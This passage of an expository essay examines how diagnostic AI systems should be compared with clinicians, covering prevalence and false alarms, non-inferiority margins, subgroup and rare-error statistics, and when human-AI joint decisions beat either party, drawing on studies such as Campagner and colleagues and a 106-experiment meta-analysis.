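| Cases found, system v reader | 90 v 80 | 1,800 v 1,600 |
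| False alarms, system v reader | 1,980 v 792 | 1,600 v 640 |
| Extra cases the system finds | 10 | 200 |
| Extra false alarms it raises | 1,188 | 960 |
| Extra false alarms per extra case | 119 | 4.8 |

The last row follows from a short formula. If *π* is the prevalence, the price of each extra case is

((1 − *π*) / *π*) × (difference in specificity / difference in sensitivity)

Here the second factor is 0.12 / 0.10, or 1.2. The first factor is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 4 at a prevalence of 20%.

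Neither the system nor the reader is better in every setting. A screening programme that follows each positive result with a biopsy would probably not accept 119 false alarms to find one more tumour, while a specialist clinic might readily accept 4.8. The acceptable limit depends on the harm of each error, which a later section works out. Overall accuracy doesn't settle the comparison either, because researchers could change which one scores higher by choosing the mix of cases. The reader is more accurate at both prevalences in the table, but in a test set where 60% of people are ill, the system scores 86.0% and the reader 84.8%.

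People and systems can also differ in how readily they order tests. MIRA ordered 51% of the blood tests available in the records, while the physicians ordered roughly 28% to 35%. The excess involved blood tests and not scans, so the direct harm is probably small. Still, some of MIRA's lead in diagnosis may come from having more results.

### ROC curves and non-inferiority margins

A single pair of figures doesn't show whether the system is worse at telling ill from healthy people or just has a lower cut-off, but the ROC curve can. The human reader is a single point on the plot, at a false-alarm rate of 8% and a sensitivity of 80%. Researchers can raise the system's cut-off until its false-alarm rate is also 8% and then compare sensitivities. If the system now finds 84% of ill people, its curve passes above the reader's point, and it is better than the reader at telling ill from healthy people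 at that setting. If it finds only 75%, the reader is better at that setting.

The reader can also change her cut-off. In the invented table in the first section, her lower cut-off gave 90% sensitivity and 86% specificity. At that cut-off she would match the system's sensitivity and, at 1% prevalence, raise 594 fewer false alarms. A clinic can ask her to be more suspicious, though she can't adjust her cut-off as precisely as software can.

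The area under the curve and the average of several readers can both mislead. The area includes false-alarm rates of 50% or more, which no screening programme would accept, so two systems with equal areas may differ a good deal in sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 8%. Researchers often average several readers into one point, which tends to understate their skill. Three readers using the three cut-offs in that table lie on the same curve, but their average, 80% sensitivity and 91.3% specificity, falls slightly below it. This gap grows as the readers' cut-offs move further apart.

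A hospital may accept a system that is no more accurate than its clinicians if it is faster or cheaper. To test whether a system is accurate enough, researchers set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest deficit they would tolerate, and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the acceptable side of it. Suppose the margin for sensitivity is five percentage points, and the system finds 88% of ill patients where clinicians find 90%. With 400 ill patients in each group, the system fails because the 95% interval runs from about 6 points worse to 2 points better. With 1,600 in each group, it passes because the interval runs from about 4 points worse to level. A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small enough study will produce one for almost any comparison. Specificity needs its own margin, because otherwise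 the system could pass by classifying more people as ill.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026), the version of the AMIE study published in *Nature*, calls AMIE non-inferior to physicians in management reasoning. The main text of the 2025 preprint states no non-inferiority margin, and it tests for differences. This hardly matters where AMIE was well ahead, but it does where the physicians scored higher. At the second visit, specialists judged that the physicians had avoided inappropriate investigations in 83% of 100 scenarios and AMIE in 79%. If the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from 15 points worse to 7 points better for AMIE, so a deficit of ten points remains possible.

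### Subgroups and rare errors

Replacing a person with a system that is more accurate on average can still leave some groups worse off. Suppose 80 of 100 women with breast cancer have ordinary breast tissue and 20 have dense tissue, which makes tumours harder to see. The system finds 76 cancers in the first group and 14 in the second. A radiologist finds 80% in both groups, or 64 and 16. The system therefore finds ten more cancers overall but two fewer among women with dense tissue. Twenty cases are too few to be sure that it is worse for these women, since 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 46% to 88%. Researchers therefore have to plan for subgroups when they decide how many patients to include. The o1 experiment, with 76 patients from one hospital, can't support a subgroup analysis, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that results may vary with patients' characteristics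 and place of care.

Severe errors are rarer still, and a study may contain none. If each case has a probability *p* of a severe error, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. A system that made no severe errors in 76 patients could therefore still make them in up to 4% of patients, or up to four a day in a department that sees 100 patients daily. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 cases without a severe error. The first safety check on MIRA covered about 56 cases, so even if it had found no severe errors, the rate could still have been as high as 5%. After a referee called this check limited, the team extended it to the full set of 574 cases, which would lower the limit to about 0.5% if no severe error appeared.

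Including more doctors in a comparison doesn't make up for using too few cases. In another o1 experiment, the model's median score for managing patients was 89%, against 34% for physicians with conventional resources. The comparison included 46 physicians, but they all worked on the same five vignettes, so a model that happened to suit those five would seem excellent. Brodeur and colleagues also used a set of teaching cases to count how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list of possible diagnoses. The model's median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than the figures for attending physicians or residents, and its clearest leads were in other tasks.

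### From test scores to practice

Even a well-designed test leaves out the person who has to use the system. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 1,298 people in the UK faced medical scenarios and had to work out what might be wrong and what to do. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to get help from one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or from any source they liked. Language models do well on medical benchmarks and get nearly perfect scores in licensing exams, but in this study they gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers. Bean and colleagues conclude that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

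A benchmark supplies the relevant facts, which a worried person may not know to mention. Someone who types "bad headache since this morning" may not say that the pain reached full strength within seconds, which can point to bleeding around the brain. A good doctor would ask how quickly it came on. Palepu and colleagues cite earlier work in which general-purpose models were considerably less accurate when they had to collect information than when they received a written case. The people in Bean's study were acting out scenarios and weren't ill themselves, and its three models are now old, so the result can't be applied directly to current systems. A newer model may ask better questions, but a higher exam score doesn't establish this.

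Test scores can also be too high if the model's training data included the test cases. MIRA runs on GPT-4o, and its team acknowledges that GPT-4o's training data may have included the public dataset from which the test patients were drawn. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this problem in published teaching cases. The model's answers included the right diagnosis in 79.8% of cases from before its training cut-off and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of Microsoft's 56 test cases appeared after the training cut-offs, and its system did about as well on them as on older ones, so memorization probably explains little of that result.

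Defenders of these systems reasonably reply that doctors also do worse in practice than in tests. It would therefore be unfair to compare a system's failures in practice with doctors' scores in a study. Doctors in a study see one case at a time, with no other patients waiting. Microsoft's participants had no time limit and spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. In the AMIE study, visits that were weeks or months apart in the scenario took place a day or two apart. Palepu and colleagues think this probably raised the physicians' scores, since they had less time to forget the patient. Brodeur and colleagues also cite the harm and expense of diagnostic error and delay as a reason to try the tools.

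Doctors and the system may not lose the same amount of accuracy when they move from tests to practice. Suppose the system scores 85% in a test and doctors score 75%. If tiredness and interruptions lower the doctors' accuracy to 65% and incomplete histories lower the system's to 70%, the system still leads. But in the tests, doctors also couldn't examine the patient, ask a colleague or see how the illness developed overnight. With that help, they might reach 78% in practice and overtake the system. Studies of stored cases can't show which example is closer to what happens in practice, and Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials in patient care.

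## When a joint decision can beat both the person and the system

A fair comparison of a system with a hospital's clinicians doesn't show how well a clinician will decide once she can see the system's output. She may use it to correct her own mistakes, or she may give up a right answer because the system gave a wrong one. Her accuracy with the system can therefore be higher than both her accuracy alone and the system's, lower than both, or in between.

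### Augmentation and complementarity

Let *u* be the accuracy of the unassisted decision, *s* the accuracy of the system alone and *a* the accuracy of the assisted decision, all on the same cases.

Augmentation: *a* > *u*

Complementarity: *a* > *u* and *a* > *s*

When a person and a system together make better decisions than either would alone (complementarity), the system has also improved the person's decisions (augmentation). But augmentation can occur without complementarity. Suppose a radiologist is right in 76% of cases on her own and in 77% with the system. The system has improved her decisions, but if it is right in 80% of cases alone, the hospital would make fewer errors by using it without her.

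Whether augmentation is good enough depends on whether the system could be used alone. A hospital that would never let the system decide alone benefits from anything that makes its radiologists more accurate. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, also count augmentation as a success but concentrate on complementarity because it gives the strongest reason to pair a person with a system.

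### Where the errors fall

Suppose a clinician is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the system is right in 900. Their joint accuracy could depend on how many cases both get wrong. The last column below assumes that someone resolves every disagreement correctly and accepts every answer on which they agree.

| Overlap of errors | Both wrong | Disagreements | Best possible joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
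| The clinician also makes all the system's errors | 100 | 100 | 90% |
| The errors are unrelated | 20 | 260 | 98% |
| They never err on the same case | 0 | 300 | 100% |

In the first row, the system is right in every disagreement, so overriding it can only lower accuracy. In the second, the system is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. A clinician who always sided with it would match its overall accuracy of 90%. To beat the system, she has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly, and she can't tell from the disagreement alone who is right.

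Donahue and colleagues illustrate the same point with doctors who grade disease severity from 0 to 5. In all three rows, a doctor alone is off by 0.75 grades on average and the system by 0.5. Patient records come in two equally common types, and the doctor gives her own view a certain weight for each type.

| | Doctor's error, type 1 and 2 | System's error, type 1 and 2 | Weight on the doctor's view, type 1 and 2 | Average error together |
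|---|---|---|---|---|
| She relies on the weaker party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 90%, 10% | 0.79 |
| She relies on the stronger party | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 25%, 75% | 0.53 |
| The same weights, but strengths differ more | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 25%, 75% | 0.45 |

The first joint result is worse than either party alone, the second is augmentation without complementarity, and the third is complementarity. In the second row, the doctor favors the more accurate party on both types of record, but the joint result is still slightly worse than the system's alone.

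In this model, the joint error on each type of record is a weighted average of the two parties' errors. Let *h* and *e* be the doctor's and the system's errors on a type, *H* and *E* their averages over all records, and *w* the weight on the doctor's view. If the system is better on average, complementarity holds exactly when

(*H* − *E*) × (average *w*) < Cov(*w*, *e* − *h*)

The covariance on the right measures how strongly the doctor shifts weight to her own judgment where the system is comparatively weak. The left side is the penalty for giving any weight to the party that is worse on average. This penalty is 0.125 in both the second and third rows, while the covariance is 0.100 in the second and 0.175 in the third.

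A constant weight therefore can't produce complementarity, because its covariance with anything is zero. No weighting can produce it if one party is at least as good as the other on every type of record. It is possible, though, even when both parties find the same cases hard. In one example of complementarity from Donahue and colleagues, the doctor and the system both do worse on the first type of record, as they might with blurred images, but the system's lead there is large.

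They also prove that when complementarity holds in their model, the error on at least one type of case is higher than with the doctor alone. If every type improved, the system would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the hospital could do no better than use the system alone. In the third row, the doctor's error on type 2 rises from 0.35 to 0.46. This would be a serious fairness objection if type 2 consisted mainly of patients from one ethnic group.

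These proofs assume that the joint error on each type lies between the errors of the two parties. That is reasonable when the doctor picks one of two answers, but less reasonable for numerical estimates. For example, if the doctor guesses two grades too high and the system guesses two grades too low, their average is exactly right.

### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner and colleagues drop the weights and count how often each of their eight patterns of right and wrong answers occurs. The table has the counts for two of the seven clinical datasets they analysed. Radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans in the first, and endoscopists diagnosed lesions in video clips of the bowel in the second.

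| Person first | System | Final decision | Label | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | | 947 | 6,464 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Spoiled agreement | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right override | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switch | 21 | 540 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right switch | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong override | 238 | 251 |
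| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Rescued agreement | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | | 82 | 1,126 |
| Total | | | | 1,548 | 10,580 |

In an override, the person keeps her first answer although the system disagrees. In a switch, she adopts the system's answer. Campagner and colleagues define two conditions:

- Human Correction: right overrides outnumber wrong overrides.
- Algorithmic Correction: right switches outnumber wrong switches.

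Human Correction is the test Meehl wanted to apply to clinicians who claimed to have found a "broken leg".

Suppose first that nobody overturns an agreement, so the final decision differs from the system's output only after an override. Each right override gains one correct decision over the system alone, and each wrong override loses one, so the assisted decision beats the system exactly when Human Correction holds. By the same reasoning, it beats the unassisted decision exactly when Algorithmic Correction holds. Under this assumption, complementarity therefore holds exactly when both corrections do, which is the paper's first theorem. If the system is more accurate than the person to begin with, Human Correction is enough by itself, because a decision that beats the system also beats the person.

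People do sometimes overturn agreements, though, so Theorem 4 gives the general condition. Complementarity holds exactly when both of these are true:

right overrides − wrong overrides > spoiled agreements − rescued agreements

right switches − wrong switches > spoiled agreements − rescued agreements

The right-hand side is the net loss from overturning agreements. Large enough corrections can offset this loss, which becomes a gain when rescued agreements outnumber spoiled ones.

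These conditions are necessary and sufficient because they rearrange the definition of complementarity. A hospital can't use them to predict whether it will achieve complementarity, because it must first observe the final decisions and check them against a reference standard. It can use them afterward to find out why a result was disappointing. Two hospitals with the same result may need opposite remedies if clinicians at one reject good advice and clinicians at the other accept bad advice.

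### Knee MRI and colorectal endoscopy

In the MRI study, the radiologists were right 76.3% of the time on their own and 77.3% with the system, while the system alone was right 80.2% of the time. They rightly overruled the system 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times, so Human Correction failed. In Theorem 4's inequality, one side is 202 − 238 = −36, which is less than the other side, 11 − 1 = 10. The difference, 46, is how many more correct decisions the system made alone than the radiologists made with it.

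The system was right in 284 of the 507 disagreements (56%). The radiologists' final answers were correct in only 248 (49%), about the same as chance. They mostly kept their first answer. They switched 16% of the time when they had been wrong and the system was right, and 9% of the time when they had been right and the system was wrong.

The endoscopists were right 77% of the time alone, the system was right 73% of the time, and the endoscopists using the system were right 80% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times, and switched to the system's answer correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. They switched far more readily than the radiologists did, and more selectively. They switched 77% of the time when the system was right and they had been wrong, and 36% of the time when the system was wrong and they had been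 right. They settled 69% of the disagreements correctly, compared with the 58% they would have settled correctly by always keeping their first answers.

The endoscopists made 540 wrong switches and 251 wrong overrides, but their willingness to switch also produced 827 corrections. A hospital that looked only at the wrong switches might conclude that the system was misleading its staff. Joint decisions can beat both the person and the system even when people often over-rely on the system.

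### Results across the seven datasets

| Task | System | Unassisted | System alone | Assisted | Overrides, right v wrong | Switches, right v wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 v 238 | 46 v 21 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 v 102 | 71 v 12 |
| Bleeding potential in colonoscopy videos | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 v 649 | 376 v 75 |
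| Inflammation in capsule endoscopy | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 v 350 | 184 v 61 |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 v 345 | 174 v 141 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 v 9 | 38 v 5 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 v 251 | 827 v 540 |

All seven datasets show augmentation, but only the last three show complementarity. Unassisted clinicians were more accurate than the system in those three and less accurate in the other four. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven datasets, so the four without complementarity failed only on Human Correction. Some failed narrowly, as in capsule endoscopy, where assisted clinicians made 21 fewer correct decisions than the system out of 4,480.

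By Campagner and colleagues' counts, under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance in the four failures. Clinicians ignored correct advice 1,339 times and followed wrong advice 169 times. In the MRI data, the radiologists' totals were 238 and 21. Clinicians who were right at first and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 86% of the time, so the system had done little to reduce their willingness to overrule it. These results fit poorly with the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a much stronger system can suppress human correction, and with its warning about users who become overly reliant on the system.

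A simpler explanation is that when a system is more accurate than the person, it is right in most of their disagreements. Someone who usually keeps her first answer will therefore be wrong more often than right when she overrules the system, even if she is no less attentive than before. In these four datasets, people would have done better to accept more of the advice or reject it more selectively, and a campaign against automation bias could have made the results worse.

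The design of the studies limits how far this applies elsewhere, because clinicians always gave their own answer before they saw the system's. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be less willing to adopt the system's than someone who sees the system's first. Over-reliance could therefore be a bigger problem in clinics where the output is already on the screen when the clinician opens the case.

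Clinicians who judge first also get a second look at each case. In the colitis study, assisted decisions had 70 more right answers than unassisted ones. Switches account for 33 of these, and the other 37 come from overturned agreements, where the clinician changed an answer after the system had supported it. The second look, rather than the system, may explain many of those changes. A control group that looked twice without advice would show how much of the gain came from the system.

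Five of the seven systems were simulated, so researchers could choose where the errors fell. Whether a joint decision beats both the person and the system depends on which cases each gets wrong, so those five studies are weak evidence about real products. Both studies of real systems found complementarity, but the X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images. Its table contains 288 decisions, although seven people judging 12 images once each would make 84. The MRI study's total is also higher than 12 radiologists judging 120 scans would produce. Repeated decisions by the same few people on the same few images provide less information than the same number of independent decisions.

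### Why no fixed rule guarantees a gain

A hospital could settle disagreements between a clinician and an AI by a fixed rule, such as following whichever is more confident, instead of relying on the clinician's judgement. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that such rules can make decisions worse even if both parties' probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 90% chance of disease are ill.

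An invented group of 70 patients illustrates the problem.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of disease | System's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Ill | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | Ill | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | Healthy | 90% | 40% |
| 6 | Healthy | 40% | 90% |

Of the 60 patients the doctor gives a 90% chance of being ill, 54 are ill. Of the ten she gives a 40% chance, four are ill. She is therefore calibrated, and so is the system. If each calls a patient ill above 50%, each is correct for 60 of the 70 patients. A rule that follows whichever is more confident wrongly calls all 12 patients in the last two rows ill, and is correct for only 54 of the 70. Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% for those 12 patients and leads to the same errors. The joint decision is therefore less accurate than either the doctor or the system alone, even though both are calibrated.

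Someone with records of past disagreements would know that such patients turn out to be healthy. Calling them healthy would give 66 right answers. The rule lacked information about how the two parties' predictions, taken together, relate to the truth.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no. If a rule is never less accurate than the weaker party, whatever the mix of cases, it must in effect follow the same party every time. The only exception is when the other party is certain, with a calibrated probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Even 95% isn't enough, because a doctor who is right in 95% of the cases they assign that probability may be right in far fewer of those where the system disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other overrides only obvious mistakes. This would be safe if people were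 never wrong when they felt certain, but a hospital would have to check whether that is true.

Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as a limit on rules that use only the overall accuracy of each party. But it also applies to the rule in the example, which had a calibrated probability from each party for every patient. Complementarity is still possible. A rule may work well in a particular hospital, and the hospital can check this by recording both predictions and the outcome for enough patients. Without such data or a further assumption, such as independent errors, it can't have a guarantee.

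### Correlated errors and double-counting

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the errors of two parties are correlated beyond a certain threshold, no rule that combines their answers using each party's confidence can outperform both of them. This is plausible, because parties that make the same mistakes can do little to correct each other. However, the threshold is not yet safe to use. The simple formula for it is for parties barely better than chance, and the proofs are only sketches. The threshold rises with accuracy in the formula, but falls towards zero for nearly perfect parties in the paper's explanation. The argument also does not cover discussions in which the two parties arrive at a new answer.

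A clinician often doesn't know how good a system is on her own patients, for example after a software update. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, model this with numerical estimates. Their "complementarity" is a gain over the person alone, which is augmentation in the terms used here. If she knew exactly how her estimates and the system's relate to the truth, she could benefit from any system that tells her something new. Suppose instead she knows only that the covariance between the system's estimates and the truth is at least *δ*. She can then be sure of a gain exactly when

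*γ* < *δ* × *v*

where *γ* is the highest possible covariance between her errors and the system's, and *v* is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. If *v* is 0.3, the errors' covariance has to stay below 30% of *δ*. An expert with little noise in her estimates can tolerate very little overlap. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, she can always find a cautious way to use the system that improves her estimates.

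Byun and Wilder found that people and language models made positively correlated errors on forecasting and social science questions, which makes it harder for a joint decision to beat both. Telling the model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. These results may not apply to diagnosis, so a hospital would have to measure the correlation between its own clinicians' errors and its system's.

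Overlap can also do harm when the clinician doesn't notice it. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a blood test then multiplies the odds by six. The odds rise from 1:9 to 6:9, which is a probability of 40%. The system uses the same blood test result and also recommends taking the disease more seriously. If the clinician treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds by six again, she gets a probability of 80%. If she treats patients above 50%, she will now treat this one because she counted the same test twice.

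In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake. They split the effect of advice into the value of the information it adds to what the person knows and a penalty for misusing the advice. Advice makes her decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value. When her information overlaps little with the system's, even a weak system helps her. At intermediate overlap, a weak system harms her decisions, but a stronger one can make the assisted decision better than either the person's or the system's alone. At high overlap, the assisted decision is never best, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the system alone as the system improves.

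In their model, the system alone eventually does best at every level of overlap if it keeps improving and people keep double-counting. That result depends on the double-counting. A doctor who can see that the recommendation rests on the blood test can give the recommendation less weight, so telling clinicians which evidence a system used could help more than slightly improving its accuracy.

### Objections to complementarity as a standard

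Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proposes a stricter benchmark, which takes the better party on each case instead of the party that is better on average. Someone who only chooses between the two answers can equal this benchmark but never beat it. In the colorectal data, at least one party was right in 87% of cases, so the endoscopists' 80% would fall short of the benchmark. For knee MRI, the benchmark is 95%, and the radiologists achieved 77%. The benchmark is useful for measuring how much better people could settle disagreements, but it is too strict for deciding whether to use a system, because no hospital can know in advance which party will be right about each patient.

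The philosophers Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, object to using even the ordinary definition as a gold standard. Researchers calculate complementarity afterwards, once they know the right answers. It doesn't show whether a clinician should believe the system about the patient in front of her, and it may not last after a software update. It is also only a relative measure, so a person who is right 40% of the time and a system that is right 45% of the time achieve it by reaching 50% together, which would be useless in most clinics. Complementarity is impossible with a perfect system because nobody can improve on the system's answers, though a doctor who always followed them would be highly reliable.

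Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside other evidence such as validation in the intended setting, results for subgroups and the monitoring of updates. Much of their criticism applies equally to sensitivity and specificity, which researchers also calculate afterwards and which hospitals still find useful for choosing a system. Their stronger criticism is that the definition treats a gain of a tenth of a point the same as one of ten points and ignores the time the gain takes. The endoscopists' three-point gain might justify a few extra seconds per lesion, but perhaps not several minutes, and the counts of right and wrong decisions don't include how long each one took.

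## Experiments with assisted clinicians

Campagner and colleagues found augmentation in all seven clinical datasets they analysed, but complementarity in only three. In other experiments too, clinicians usually decide better with a system's output than without it, but seldom clearly beat the system alone. Many studies compare assisted clinicians only with unassisted ones. In routine care, researchers often can't compare them with the system alone, because no system there treats patients by itself.

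### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126, that all reported how well people did alone, the system did alone and the two did together. Many experiments had several conditions, so the analysis contains 370 effects.

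Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

*g* = (average score together − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

with a correction for small samples. Suppose unassisted doctors average 70 points in a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.64 means that assisted doctors average 76.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical assisted doctor then does better than about 74% of unassisted ones. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

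| People and system together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better party | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better party, where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better party, where the system was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people in the experiments did better with a system's help than alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination tended to beat both, however, when people were stronger than the system. When the system was stronger, the combination tended to do worse than the system alone, although people gained even more from its help than usual (*g* = 0.74 against people alone).

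One experiment shows both results. It used the same interface, pool of participants and level of system accuracy for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying photographs of birds.

| Task | People alone | System alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the system. The simpler explanation for the knee MRI result could also apply here. A stronger system is right in more of its disagreements with people, so it is harder to outperform.

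The percentages allow a rough test of the two explanations, assuming that the errors were unrelated and that people always chose one of the two answers. When exactly one answer was right, people had to choose it 69% of the time for hotel reviews to match the system's accuracy, and they did so about 60% of the time. For birds, they had to choose it 61% of the time to match their own unassisted accuracy, and they did so about 86% of the time. The required rate was only a little lower for birds, so most of the difference came from better choices. This supports Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation, at least in this experiment.

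Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. When the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did somewhat better (*g* = +0.19), but this gain was based on only 34 effects and could be due to chance. Diagnosis and bail decisions are tasks of the first type, while drafting a discharge letter is closer to the second.

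These averages are a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect, because about 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The analysis also predates current language models and is not mainly about medicine, since its participants included students and paid online workers as well as doctors. Its benchmark, the higher of the human and system scores, is slightly too hard to beat because luck inflates the higher of two noisy scores. This bias is largest where people and the system are about equally good, so it can't explain much of the loss where the system was far ahead.

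### Chest X-rays and melanoma

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalyses two studies in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support, as part of its work on how to sample cases for such comparisons. One study used chest X-rays and the other suspected melanomas. Together they provide six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician's judgement of one case.

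The clinicians and the systems gave probabilities, so the scoring rule rewards well-judged confidence as well as right answers. If *p* is the stated probability of disease, and *y* is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one, the score is

1 − (*p* − *y*)²

The scores here are Brier scores subtracted from 1, so higher is better. A doctor who puts the chance of disease at 80% scores 0.96 if the patient is ill and 0.36 if the patient is healthy. A doctor who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

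The table shows how much better or worse assisted clinicians did than each alternative, with standard errors in parentheses. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows how much of the gap between unassisted clinicians and the system was closed by assistance.

| Setting | Reads | Against the system alone | Against clinicians alone | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | −0.0175 (0.0055) | +0.0056 (0.0026) | 24% |
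| X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | −0.0143 (0.0063) | +0.0024 (0.0031) | 14% |
| X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | −0.0246 (0.0091) | +0.0185 (0.0073) | 43% |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | −0.0157 (0.0073) | +0.0106 (0.0076) | 40% |
| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | −0.0206 (0.0108) | +0.0836 (0.0107) | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | −0.0328 (0.0108) | +0.0713 (0.0107) | 68% |

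Assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted ones in all six settings and lower than the system alone in all six. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically clear if it is at least about two standard errors. The gain over unassisted clinicians is clear in four settings, but not in the two where radiologists also had the patient's history. The deficit against the system is clear in five settings and borderline for melanoma without explanations. Khosravi and Huo describe the system's margins as far larger than their standard errors, but the margins range from only 1.9 to 3.2 standard errors.

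Assistance helped clinicians much more with melanoma than with X-rays. It closed most of the performance gap between clinicians and the system for melanoma, but less than a quarter of the gap for radiologists in the larger X-ray design. A hospital that checked only whether assistance helped would count nearly all these settings as successes and might not notice how far its radiologists still fell short of the system.

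Overconfidence can lower a score without causing more wrong decisions. Suppose a radiologist and a system both put nine cases out of ten on the correct side of 50%. The system always says 90% or 10% and scores 0.91 on average, while the radiologist always says 100% or 0% and scores 0.90. If both are right in only eight cases out of ten, and the system says 80% or 20% while the radiologist still says 100% or 0%, the gap grows to 0.04. The X-ray deficits lie between 0.014 and 0.025, so overconfidence alone could produce them even if the assisted radiologists' yes-or-no decisions were as good as the system's. Comparing sensitivity and specificity would show whether this happened.

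Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, and remembering it could have affected their later answers. Outside medicine, Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone 18.89% and the two together 31.11%. People alone did much better than the AI alone, so the gain from working together fits the pattern in the meta-analysis.

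### Language models on written cases

A doctor can ask a language model why it suggests a diagnosis or point out a fact it missed, which might help her decide when to follow its suggestions. But in an early trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues in 2024, physicians who could use a standard chatbot did not diagnose written cases significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, and they did significantly worse than the model alone, whose median score was 92%.

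Several of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a doctor. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested it with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. One group read the model's analysis before giving their own. The other group first answered using conventional resources such as PubMed and Google, then pasted their answers into the system. The model gave its own analysis, listed points of agreement and disagreement, and criticised each diagnosis, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

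Two physicians scored the answers out of 19 without knowing who or what had written them. Scores depended on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. They therefore measure the quality of the reasoning as well as the share of correct diagnoses.

Physicians scored 75% without the model, 85% when they saw its analysis first (a gain of 9.9 points, 95% interval 4.7 to 15) and 82% when they gave their own answer first (a gain of 6.8 points, 4.0 to 9.6). The two orders did not clearly differ overall, but physicians who saw the model's analysis first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care.

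When physicians answered first and then consulted the model, their score for these parts rose in 52 of 146 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Eleven of the 12 falls were by one point out of four, while eight of the rises were from zero to full marks.

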